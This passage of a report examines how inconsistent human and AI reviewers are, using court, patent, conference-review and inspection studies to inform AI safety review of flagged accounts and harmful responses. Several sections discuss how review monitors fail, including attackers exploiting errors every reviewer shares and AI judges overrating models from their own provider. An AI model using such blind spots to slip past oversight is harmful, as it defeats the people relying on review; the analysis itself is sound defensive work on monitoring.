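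The differences between judges seem to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who had seemed one point worse than the algorithm in the first half was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second. But the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show reliably how good a given judge was.

An organisation could not have identified the skilled judges by counting how often they overruled the algorithm, because better and worse judges did so at similar rates and for similar defendants. Years of experience did not predict skill either, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The main difference seems to be how judges used information the algorithm lacked. The less skilled judges detained more low-risk people after some other defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime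 while on release. In a survey, they also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems.

### What the extrapolation assumes

The method relies on random assignment, which in this court holds among cases from the same shift and period. It also assumes that the trend across judges continues to a release rate of 100%. It doesn't need monotonicity, so judges may rank defendants differently.

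That assumption can fail if leniency and skill are correlated. Suppose the lenient code reviewer is unusually good at spotting faults, so that only 7% of the changes they merge are faulty. A straight line through the three reviewers would then reach 7.7% at a merge rate of 100%, although the true figure is still 9%. This error shrinks as reviewers get closer to merging everything, because skill can't affect the fault rate of a reviewer who merges every change.

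Many of the bail judges released nearly all low-risk defendants, so the line did not have to extend far. In a more cautious version, Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, then allowed for the best and worst possible outcomes among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, so the extrapolation is unlikely to explain the main result.

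The study also assumes that judges were trying to prevent the misconduct it measured. If some cared mainly about violent crime, they might look unskilled only because they accepted more missed court dates. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes, only missed court dates or only new arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

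This second assumption is harder to meet in AI review. A code reviewer may reject a change because it is hard to maintain, even though it would never cause a fault. If faults are the only outcome in the data, that reviewer will look unskilled. The team would have to record the reason for each rejection and limit the comparison to changes that reviewers rejected as unsafe.

### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

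A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the bail study. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests in which a judge decided whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature. In a random half of cases, the judge also saw the recommendation of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment.

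Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 6 percentage points more often, but the decisions became no more accurate. Random assignment makes this comparison possible despite the hidden outcomes. Suppose an unknown share of arrestees would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. That share is about the same in the cases with the score and the cases without it. If the judge releases two percentage points more of these people when shown the score, unnecessary bail must fall by two points, so the change can be measured without knowing the share. A company could use the same design to test whether an automated risk score helps its approvers, by showing the score for a random half of cases.

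The algorithm never decided cases alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits for how it would have done. It would have imposed clearly more unnecessary bail than the judge, and it showed no clear advantage in avoiding releases that led to new crimes. Llama 3, an older open language model, also imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge when given the same information.

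Whether the judge was better overall depends on the relative weight of the two errors. With new crimes as the outcome, the judge was clearly better only if one unnecessary bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release that leads to a crime. At lower ratios, the results were inconclusive. The longer 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. The algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio tested. The data are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method.

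Both studies can be right, mainly because they compare people with algorithms in different ways. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate equal, while the Dane County study used the algorithm's own, harsher cut-off. In cases where the judge did not see the score, the judge required cash bail 25% of the time, and the algorithm would have required it 36% of the time. A harsher rule tends to raise more false alarms even if it ranks people better.

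In the code example, the program rejects 300 of the 1,000 changes at the strict reviewer's rejection rate and raises 238 false alarms, compared with the reviewer's 252. Only 90 of the changes are faulty, so if the company sets the program to reject 500, it will raise at least 410 false alarms. The program would then look worse than the reviewer, although it still ranks the changes in the same order. A company that wants to replace approvers with an automated check should therefore compare the two at the same rejection rate first, and choose the cut-off separately.

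The algorithms also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its own score, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that people in Dane County with high and low scores missed court dates at surprisingly similar rates. Dane County's decision-makers may also have been more skilled than most of the city's judges, but the trial did not measure individual skill.

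In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that giving judges these scores has had at most modest effects on their decisions. They also point out that an algorithm that predicts better than judges may still not improve their decisions when they use it as advice. So an automated monitor's good test score doesn't show that human reviewers will decide better with its help.

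### What a suspension does to later misuse

Whether a verdict was accurate is a separate question from what it caused, because a verdict can be right about the risk and still change nothing. Danser and colleagues estimated that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrestees in Dane County. The other 95% would either get into trouble or stay out of it whatever the judge decided.

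An AI company might have staff who review accounts flagged for misuse and can suspend them for a week. Suppose the company wants to know whether a suspension makes users less likely to misuse the system over the following three months. It would count misuse on any account it can link to the same person, since a suspended user may open another. A week's suspension is easier to study than a permanent ban because, once it ends, all users can misuse the system again.

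Suppose reviewers suspend the users who are most likely to reoffend, and 30% of them misuse the system again, compared with 20% of the other users. Simply comparing the two rates would mislead the company into thinking that suspension makes people behave worse.

If chance assigns the accounts, the company can compare reviewers instead. It divides them into a strict half and a lenient half, based on their verdicts in earlier months:

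| | Strict reviewers | Lenient reviewers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users suspended | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Users who misused the system again | 22% | 26% | −4 points |

The two halves received similar users, so the 4-point difference must come from what the reviewers did. If the two groups of reviewers differed only in whom they suspended, 20 more suspensions per 100 users prevented four users from reoffending. Each extra suspension reduced the chance of further misuse by 4/20, or 20 percentage points, on average. Economists call reviewer leniency an *instrument* because it changes the verdict for reasons unrelated to the user.

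The estimate needs many cases. With 2,000 accounts in each half, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 33 points. If the two halves had closer suspension rates, the range would be wider.

The approach works when each case has its own later outcome, as accounts and code changes do. It can't measure the effect of a single rater's choice between two chatbot answers, because the company trains one model on all the raters' choices together.

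### When reviewers differ in more than the verdict

The calculation is valid only if the reviewer affects later misuse through the suspension alone. This is the *exclusion condition*, and it is probably the one most likely to fail in AI review. Reviewers who suspend more users may also write longer warnings, limit what an account can do or watch it more closely afterwards.

Even a small effect of this kind can badly distort the estimate, because the calculation divides it by the 20-point gap in suspension rates. Suppose strict reviewers write longer warnings to everyone, suspended or not, and these warnings reduce later misuse by 2 points. Only the other 2 points of the difference come from suspensions, so the true effect of a suspension is 2/20, or 10 points, half the original estimate.

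Random assignment doesn't protect against this problem, because the warnings come after the assignment. The best protection is to limit what reviewers can vary, for example by having software send the same warning to every user with the same verdict. The company should also log everything else a reviewer does to an account and check whether stricter reviewers take more of these actions.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend a similar check for patents. They consider the exclusion condition plausible there because examiners do little besides approving or refusing applications. But examiners also differ in speed, and a quick answer may help a startup by removing uncertainty. An analyst can test for this by treating review time as if it were an outcome of the patent decision. A clear relationship between the two would be a reason to doubt the exclusion condition.

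If the exclusion condition fails, the company can still conclude that sending a user to a stricter reviewer reduced later misuse by 4 points, but it can't tell how much of that reduction came from the suspensions.

### Leaving the case at hand out of the reviewer's rate

Measuring reviewers' leniency from earlier months wastes data, and the reviewers may have changed since then. But if an analyst uses the same cases to measure both leniency and outcomes, each verdict affects its reviewer's measured leniency.

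Suppose every reviewer has ten cases and all are equally strict, with a 40% chance of suspending any user. For a user who gets suspended, the reviewer's measured suspension rate averages 46%, because one of the ten verdicts is certain to be a suspension. For a user who doesn't, it averages 36%. The analyst would see a 10-point difference in strictness that doesn't exist. Since reviewers tend to suspend the worst users, those users would also appear to have had the strictest reviewers. This biases the result back towards the misleading simple comparison.

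Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the size of this bias in the standard method, *two-stage least squares*. The method keeps about 1/F of the simple comparison's bias, where F is the observed variance in reviewers' rates divided by the variance due to chance. For the earlier pool of 20 reviewers, these variances were 36 and 16, so F is 2.25 and the method would keep about 44% of the bias, even though the reviewers really do differ.

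The solution is to calculate each reviewer's rate from all their cases except the one at hand. In the example, the rate is then 40% whether or not the reviewer suspended the user.

Analysts usually measure leniency relative to the average of a group, such as all flagged accounts that week. If they leave a case out of the reviewer's rate but keep it in the group's average, they introduce a new bias. If that case ended in a suspension, it raises the group's average, which makes the reviewer look more lenient by comparison. When there are many small groups, this bias can be as large as the one that leaving the case out was meant to remove, and it usually runs in the opposite direction.

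The *unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator* (UJIVE) avoids both problems by leaving the case out of the whole calculation of relative leniency. A "jackknife" repeats a calculation with one case left out each time. If a reviewer receives a batch of similar cases at once, the analyst may have to leave out the entire batch.

### What a first patent did for startups

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tested these methods on the 32,514 first-time patent applications by startups, of which the patent office approved 65%. The table shows how much a first patent raised the chance of each later outcome, in percentage points, with the margin of error:

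| Later outcome | Simple comparison | Two-stage least squares | UJIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The startup files another application | 23 ± 1 | 23 ± 3 | 17 ± 11 |
| It gets another patent | 22 ± 1 | 24 ± 3 | 26 ± 10 |
| Someone cites its later patents | 16 ± 1 | 17 ± 3 | 18 ± 10 |

By all three methods, a first patent increases later innovation, at least as measured by patents. The original study of these startups measured leniency differently, using examiners' earlier approval rates. With that measure, the effect on filing another application is about 27 points, compared with the UJIVE estimate of 17.

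Two-stage least squares looks three to four times as precise as UJIVE, but much of that precision is false because the method partly reproduces the simple comparison. UJIVE's wider margins of error reflect how little anyone can learn from differences between examiners, even with more than 32,000 applications. Those margins include the simple comparison's result for all three outcomes, so the data don't prove that the simple comparison was wrong, though it took a better method to show this.

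An AI company with 2,000 reviewed accounts should expect much less certainty than these researchers had. It can reduce the uncertainty by recording the outcome of every case and by giving each reviewer more cases, which makes each reviewer's leniency easier to estimate.

The estimates apply only to applications whose outcome depended on the examiner, which economists call *compliers*. An invention that every examiner would approve can't be used to estimate what patents do, because no similar invention went without one. The method also gives more weight to comparisons between examiners who differ greatly in leniency.

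An analyst can estimate what the compliers are like to judge whether the results apply more widely. Here they resembled the other startups in venture capital funding and in the complexity of their applications. The European Patent Office had approved an estimated 20% of the compliers' inventions, compared with 37% overall. The estimate uses only the 3,287 startups that also applied in Europe. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits Lemley and Sampat's finding that the examiner mattered most for inventions the European office had refused.

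In the suspension example, the compliers are the users whom strict reviewers would suspend and lenient ones would not. The 20-point effect could help the company decide whether to suspend more or fewer of these borderline users. It doesn't show what would happen if the company stopped suspending the worst offenders, because every reviewer would suspend them.

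## What reviewer differences do to reliability, and what second reviews and panels change

A team that catches 70% of harmful cases on average can be less reliable than one in which every reviewer catches 70%, because a few reviewers may account for most of its misses. Suppose half the reviewers catch 90% of harmful cases and half catch 50%, and one randomly chosen reviewer gets all three of a user's attempts to get help with the same attack. A strong reviewer misses all three 0.1% of the time and a weak one 12.5% of the time, so the overall chance of missing all three is 6.3%. If every reviewer caught 70%, it would be 2.7%. With ten linked cases, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 170,000 if every reviewer caught 70%.

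Sending each attempt to a different random reviewer brings the chance of missing all three back to 2.7%. This helps when catching one attempt is enough, for instance because the company then examines the whole account. It hurts when a single miss can do damage, such as when one agent issues three dangerous commands. At least one command then gets through 66% of the time with separate reviewers and 57% with a single reviewer. The expected number of misses is 0.9 out of three either way.

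### False trends when the reviewers change

Suppose a company has people review 10,000 responses from each of two models, and 10% of each model's responses are harmful. For the first model, strong and weak reviewers each do half the work, and together they flag 700 of the 1,000 harmful responses. Some strong reviewers leave before the second evaluation, and the remaining strong reviewers do only a quarter of the work, so the team flags 600. The second model looks about 14% safer, although both models produce harmful responses at the same rate. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the difference would pass a standard significance test, and reviewing more responses would make the improvement look more certain.

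Ordinary turnover among reviewers is enough to make the measured rate of harm vary between evaluations. If each evaluation uses 20 new people from the same half-strong, half-weak population, the choice of reviewers alone gives that rate a standard deviation of about 0.45 percentage points. The choice of responses adds only about 0.26 points. A margin of error that accounts for the choice of responses but not the choice of reviewers is therefore much too narrow.

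The best protection is to have the same people review both models' responses in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. If the old team has gone, the new team can re-review a random sample of the old model's responses. If it flags 6% where the old team flagged 7%, the difference comes from the reviewers.

### Two committees, the same papers

Outcomes still depend on who gets the case even with more reviewers, discussion and a supervisor. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment as program chairs, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the larger 2021 experiment. Papers normally had at least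 three reviewers and an area chair, who oversaw the reviews.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee did not match | 49% | 51% |

If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of them. The 23% figure slightly understates their disagreement because it counts as agreement 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%. However, some authors wrote careful replies only to the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have created some disagreement.

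On 24 of the papers in 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

The committees were least consistent at picking out rare cases. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics review, which is probably the closest thing at NeurIPS to a safety flag. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, again with only three in common. They made the same decision about flagging on 96% of papers, but when one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13% of the time.

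Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and the committees did not really disagree. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee was right. The responses cover only 99 of the 203 papers, and the chairs who responded may have been unusually sure of their decisions.

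More consistent committees would not necessarily have chosen better papers. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They also found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the papers accepted in 2014, and only a weak one (0.22) among the rejected papers they could trace. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which lowers any correlation. Still, the result gives little reason to think that the choices the committees agreed on were right.

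Cortes and Lawrence see some value in inconsistent errors, because a type of paper that every committee wrongly rejects never gets accepted. Consistent errors are also a problem in safety review, where an attacker who finds a mistake that every reviewer makes can exploit it each time.

### What a voting rule changes

If 70% of reviewers would flag a case, two reviewers drawn at random disagree about it 42% of the time. Two panels of three that decide by majority disagree 34% of the time, and two panels of five disagree 27% of the time. Panels don't reduce disagreement when reviewers are evenly split on a case, because two majority panels of any size would still disagree half the time.

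Other rules mostly exchange one kind of error for another. Suppose a queue contains 100 harmful responses, each of which 70% of reviewers would flag, and 900 harmless ones, each of which 10% would flag:

| Rule | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Two panels disagree about a harmful response | Two panels disagree about a harmless response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30 | 90 | 42% | 18% |
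| Majority of three | 22 | 25 | 34% | 5% |
| One flag of three stops the response | 3 | 244 | 5% | 40% |
| All three must flag | 66 | 1 | 45% | 0.2% |

The one-flag rule nearly eliminates misses and treats harmful responses consistently. But it also stops over a quarter of harmless responses, and which ones it stops depends heavily on who is on the panel. Requiring a unanimous vote to stop a response has the opposite effect. Either rule can be the right choice if one kind of error is much worse than the other, but a team should first check whether telling single reviewers to be stricter or more lenient would give similar results with a third of the work.

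The NeurIPS results show the same shift in practice. Each 2021 committee alone accepted about 23% of the duplicated papers. Accepting a paper if either committee approved it would raise the rate to 34%, and requiring both to approve would lower it to 11%. The conference used the first rule, except where one committee found a fatal flaw, so it accepted 92 papers that it would otherwise have rejected.

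A majority vote is less accurate than a single reviewer when most reviewers in the pool are wrong. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, only 31% of workers caught AI suggestions that broke the definitions in their instructions. A majority vote of three such workers would catch 23% of these suggestions, and a vote of nine only 11%. If a flag from any one of three workers were enough, they would catch 67% but raise more false alarms.

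### Averaging scores

For graded scores, the *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts how much reliability improves when several raters score each case. If r is the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a single-rater ICC of 0.27, three raters together have a reliability of 0.53 (0.81 / 1.54), and five have 0.65. Reaching 0.80 takes about eleven. The psychiatrists' ICCs for different factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, so reaching 0.80 would take about ten psychiatrists for the factor they agreed on most and about 40 for the one they agreed on least.

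The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, and real panels may be less reliable than it predicts. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance in 2014 scores into 1.28 from the papers, 0.24 from differences in reviewers' strictness, and 1.27 from reviewers' individual opinions of particular papers. After adjustment for strictness, a single score has a reliability of about 0.50. The formula then predicts 0.75 for the average of three reviewers' scores, but the two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55.

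A simulation by Cortes and Lawrence, based on the same split, also overestimated agreement. It predicted that two committees of three would share about 62% of their accepted papers, but the real committees shared only half. With 166 papers, that gap could be due to chance, but the 2021 experiment used five times as many and also found about half, which makes chance less likely. Perhaps discussion led reviewers on the same committee to share opinions that the other committee did not hold.

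Averaging also can't remove an error that the whole pool shares. If psychiatrists on average score a certain kind of response half a point too high, averaging three or 300 of their scores won't correct that. Reliability still rises towards 1 as raters are added, because the formula counts whatever the raters have in common as signal.

Jafari and colleagues go further and argue that neither averaging nor adding raters can resolve disagreement like the psychiatrists'. They say that averaging several coherent clinical philosophies produces an arithmetic compromise that erases all of them. They are right that averaging can't settle which philosophy a chatbot should follow. But a larger, randomly chosen panel makes the score depend less on who happened to be available, so averaging can still help an organisation that wants the profession's average view.

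### Whether the second reviewer sees the first verdict

A *blind* second reviewer judges the case without knowing the first verdict, while a *sighted* one knows it from the start. Sighted review is quicker and lets the second reviewer concentrate on the first one's reasoning, but it also encourages them to defer to it. If 70% of reviewers would flag a harmful response, as in the earlier example, and one flag is enough to stop it, both reviewers miss it 9% of the time under blind review. If a sighted reviewer adopts the first verdict in half of cases, both miss it nearly 20% of the time. The disagreement rate also halves, from 42% to 21%, so sighted review looks more consistent even though it misses more harmful responses.

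Having two reviewers judge a case independently and then discuss it may keep the benefits of both steps. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of two others who had discussed the same proposals separately. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. Averaging the two partners' pre-discussion scores gave 57%, which suggests that the improvement came from the discussion and not just from combining two people's scores.

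However, the 68% rests on only about 60 comparisons, so the gain over 59% could easily be chance. Across all levels of confidence, agreement fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after. Discussion may have done more to help researchers recognise which of their judgments were solid than to improve those judgments. The experiment also didn't include sighted reviewers, so it can't show how much they defer.

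The recorded conversations suggest that a second person can fix some disagreements but not others. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal; in 6%, both found the text confusing; and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. A colleague can often clear these up quickly. Another 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

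### Where to spend extra reviews

Reviewing every case three times takes a lot of reviewers' time, most of it spent on cases where everyone agrees. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that conferences use spare reviews on papers near the line between acceptance and rejection. Before anyone reviews the papers, a language model would compare them in pairs, and a statistical model would turn the results into a ranking. Papers near the expected cut-off would get one extra human reviewer. The ranking would not be used in acceptance decisions or shown to the people making them.

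To test the idea, Epstein and colleagues ran 20,000 comparisons on 1,000 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR 2025, at a cost of about $120. They defined the borderline group as the 30% of papers closest to the cut-off. Of the papers the model placed in this group, 41% belonged there according to the human scores and decisions, compared with 30% for a random choice. They also estimated that adding or removing one review would change the decision more often for borderline papers, by 2.4 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 4.5.

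Giving spare reviews to papers predicted to be borderline has a tiny benefit. At a conference with 30,000 submissions and 9,000 spare reviews, Epstein and colleagues expect it to improve about 24 more decisions than giving the reviews to random papers. Even perfect predictions would raise that only to about 150. The estimate also treats a changed decision as an improvement, though nobody knows which decision was right.

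Asking reviewers to mark close calls would find only some of the disputed cases. In 2021, NeurIPS chairs could note that a paper might move up or down. The disagreement rate was 23%, and it was still 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues no longer counted splits as disagreements if such a note explained them.

AI review teams can often wait for the first verdicts before deciding whether a case needs another reviewer, because a review takes minutes instead of months. The most efficient plan is then to give every case two blind reviews and add a third only when they disagree. This produces the same verdicts as a majority of three, since a third vote can't overturn two that match. If the first two reviewers disagree on 20% of cases, 2,000 cases need 4,400 reviews instead of 6,000. The third reviewer should not know that the vote is tied, or they may treat the case as more doubtful.

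### Adjusting scores for leniency

If one rater scores half a point lower than colleagues on comparable cases, an analyst can add half a point to that rater's scores. The adjustment needs no extra reviews, and NeurIPS chairs have made it since at least 2005. The gain is modest when raters differ mainly in other ways. In the 2014 data, removing differences in strictness raises the reliability of a single reviewer's score from 0.46 to 0.50, about the same gain as going from 1 to 1.2 reviewers per paper.

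Applying a single adjustment to all of a person's scores can also make some of them less accurate. Psychiatrist C scored lower than A on quality and higher on the harm factors, so a correction based on C's overall average would move the harm scores in the wrong direction. An adjustment also can't restore distinctions that a rater never made. C gave nearly every response the same score for boundaries, and adding a point to all of them would not show which were better. The adjustment should be smaller for raters with few cases, for the same reasons that justify shrinkage.

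Yes-or-no verdicts are harder to adjust, because a team that knows a reviewer is lenient still can't tell which of that reviewer's approvals were mistakes. The team can correct the overall flag rate, or send a random share of the approvals to another reviewer.

### AI models as second reviewers

An AI model can review every case at little cost, but its overall catch rate does not show how much it adds to human review. Suppose human reviewers miss 30 of 100 harmful responses and a model catches 60 of the 100. If what the model catches is unrelated to what the humans catch, it will find 18 of the 30 they missed. If it mostly catches the same obvious cases as the humans, it might find only three. A company should therefore test the model on cases its reviewers have missed.

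A model may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. The overrating was worst for models from the judge's own provider. A second reviewer from another provider is a sensible precaution, though adding more models helps less than one might expect.

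*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families together provided about as much information as two independent votes, and that no way of weighting the votes could recover more. By the usual formula for correlated votes, nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and a hundred would still be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. For judges that check facts from memory, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking a claim against source material, instead of adding more judges, when the panel's approval is likely to reflect a shared mistake.

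The *TASTE* benchmark tests whether models can match experts on a question with no answer to look up. It contains 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that a researcher clearly preferred. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. The other frontier models did no better than chance could explain, and two that were among the best on general tests of AI agents, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. With so few pairs, each result has a margin of error of about 10 points.

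The human figure applies only to clear cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which a researcher was highly confident and saw a large difference in quality. Before that filtering, researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the model used little text to reason and could not search the web.

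The models disagreed with the researcher partly because they applied a different standard. Fable 5 matched the researcher on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Its overall result implies that it matched only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on it. Hiding the question raised their agreement on those pairs by 17 points. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places, so a team that uses a model to compare outputs should run it in both orders.

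Models do much better when test results can show whether they are right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments to solve eight AI research problems, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power of the best human expert to reach the same score. Designing experiments is a different task from judging someone else's proposal, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the August test. Even so, the contrast suggests using AI second reviewers first where they can run a test, such as on an agent's code changes, and relying on them less where the decision depends on what people consider harmful.

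When one AI reviewer handles the whole queue, outcomes no longer depend on which reviewer gets a case. But an attack that gets past it once will probably get past it every time, so its misses can cluster.

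## Written standards, training and feedback

Second reviews and panels do not change how each reviewer judges cases. An organisation can also try to make those judgments more consistent by writing tighter rules, having reviewers compare their work, or testing them on cases with known answers. The best evidence on rules comes from American federal courts, which had binding sentencing guidelines from 1987 until 2005.

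### Sentencing guidelines, first binding and then advisory

Under the federal guidelines, a judge rates the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record, and the two ratings together give a range of prison terms. When the guidelines were binding, judges rarely went outside the range.

Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, summarises two studies of how differences between judges changed after sentencing guidelines were introduced. Anderson, Kling and Stith found that the gap in sentence length between two typical judges narrowed from 17% before the guidelines to 11% in 1988–1993. In months, the gap shrank proportionally less, from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences grew longer on average. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found that the judge accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–1985 and 1.24% ten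 years later. Both studies compare one period with another, so other changes in the courts could explain part of the improvement.

In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines were only advisory. Trial judges still calculated the range but could depart from it more freely, and in further rulings in 2007 the Court told appeal courts to defer to trial judges. The share of sentencing appeals that succeeded fell from 36% in 2006 to 26% in 2008.

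Yang linked 636,063 cases from 2000 to 2009 to the judges who decided them and compared judges within the same court. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, the typical gap between two judges rose from about three months to about six.

Judges had written guidelines in both periods, so a written standard evidently has less effect when nobody has to follow it. However, the ruling applied to every judge at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Yang's published article (2014) also finds that prosecutors seem to have decided when to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences based on who the judge was, so their choices may explain part of the increase. An AI company could have the same problem if its reviewers follow strict rules but the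 staff who sort incoming cases decide which rule applies.

Judges also used their new freedom very differently. In Scott's study of ten Boston judges, which Yang cites, some continued to sentence below the range in about 16% of cases, while others did so in up to 53%. Judges appointed after *Booker* were less attached to the guidelines than those who had worked under the binding version. If reviewers follow a rule mainly out of habit, staff turnover may lead to the rule being followed less closely.

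### Inspectors who scored the same kitchens

In 2014 the health department for Seattle and King County began a trial of peer review among its food-safety inspectors. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, helped design it. The department randomly assigned half of its inspectors to take part. For 16 weeks, each participant spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections, scored violations separately and then compared their scores. The group also met weekly to work through the parts of the health code that caused the most confusion.

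Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, report that paired inspectors cited major violations differently in 60% of joint inspections, even when they agreed about the risk. An inspection covers many items, so they would have disagreed less often about any single item.

The main results come from more than 28,000 inspections that people in both groups carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations they detected by 17% to 19% and made inspectors more alike. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations. If everyone had moved towards the average, strict inspectors would have cited less and the total would have changed little.

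Some of the improvement was probably in the inspectors' skill. One inspector with 18 years' experience always asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer that looks clean can carry salmonella inside. Three colleagues said they had learned from him.

The trial can't show which part of the programme worked, because the same people got the joint visits, the meetings and the new guidance. It also had no answer key to confirm that the extra violations were real. Substantial differences between inspectors remained. The county made peer review permanent for all inspectors.

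When the county later began displaying ratings at restaurants, inspectors instead cited fewer critical violations, although independent observers found no matching improvement in the kitchens. Reviewers of AI systems might also become more lenient if their verdicts count toward a public safety score.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides veterans' appeals of decisions on their benefits. For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time lawyers checked a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct it before issuing the decision.

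Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, studied nearly 600,000 cases and found that quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed decisions or how often the court above the Board overturned or returned them. The estimates are precise, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

The better explanation is that the team looked for too few errors. The Board told Congress that its decisions were 91% to 95% accurate, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. At those rates, only 5% to 9% of the reviewed drafts would have led to a memo, and the review couldn't improve the rest. When the team had found no error and the veteran appealed, the court sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time. The team therefore passed many decisions that the court would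 not accept, though the rate across all decisions may be lower because veterans probably appeal the weakest ones.

The team had a reason to be lenient, because every error it recorded lowered the accuracy rate the Board published. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. Ames had run the review office. The King County inspectors had no published accuracy rate to protect, and the department used their disagreements to decide what to teach.

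The two studies also differed in what they randomized. King County randomly chose inspectors, so its trial could detect a lasting change in how they worked. The Board randomly chose drafts, and comparing a judge's reviewed and unreviewed drafts would not have shown whether memos had taught the judge to write better decisions in general, because both sets would have improved. There is little sign of such learning, though. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) found that the court had sent back about 80% of appealed decisions over the previous three fiscal years. The veterans' study is therefore strong evidence against this way of correcting drafts, but weaker evidence on whether feedback can train judges.

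### Practice on cases with known answers

In peer grading, *calibration* means comparing a student's review with a standard, usually a teacher's review of the same work (Song, Gehringer and colleagues, 2016, *Toward Better Training in Peer Assessment*). Paul, Shah and colleagues (2025) reviewed 87 studies of peer grading in *Optimizing Peer Grading*. In one system, half of the work each student reviewed already had an instructor's grade. In another, students had to match the instructor at least 60% of the time before reviewing their classmates.

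In one of the studies, such practice papers cut the mean squared error of grades by up to 39 points. Students may not have graded any better, because an instructor can also use their practice scores to correct the grades they give afterwards. An AI team should distinguish between training reviewers and correcting their verdicts, since a correction doesn't change how the reviewer judges the next case.

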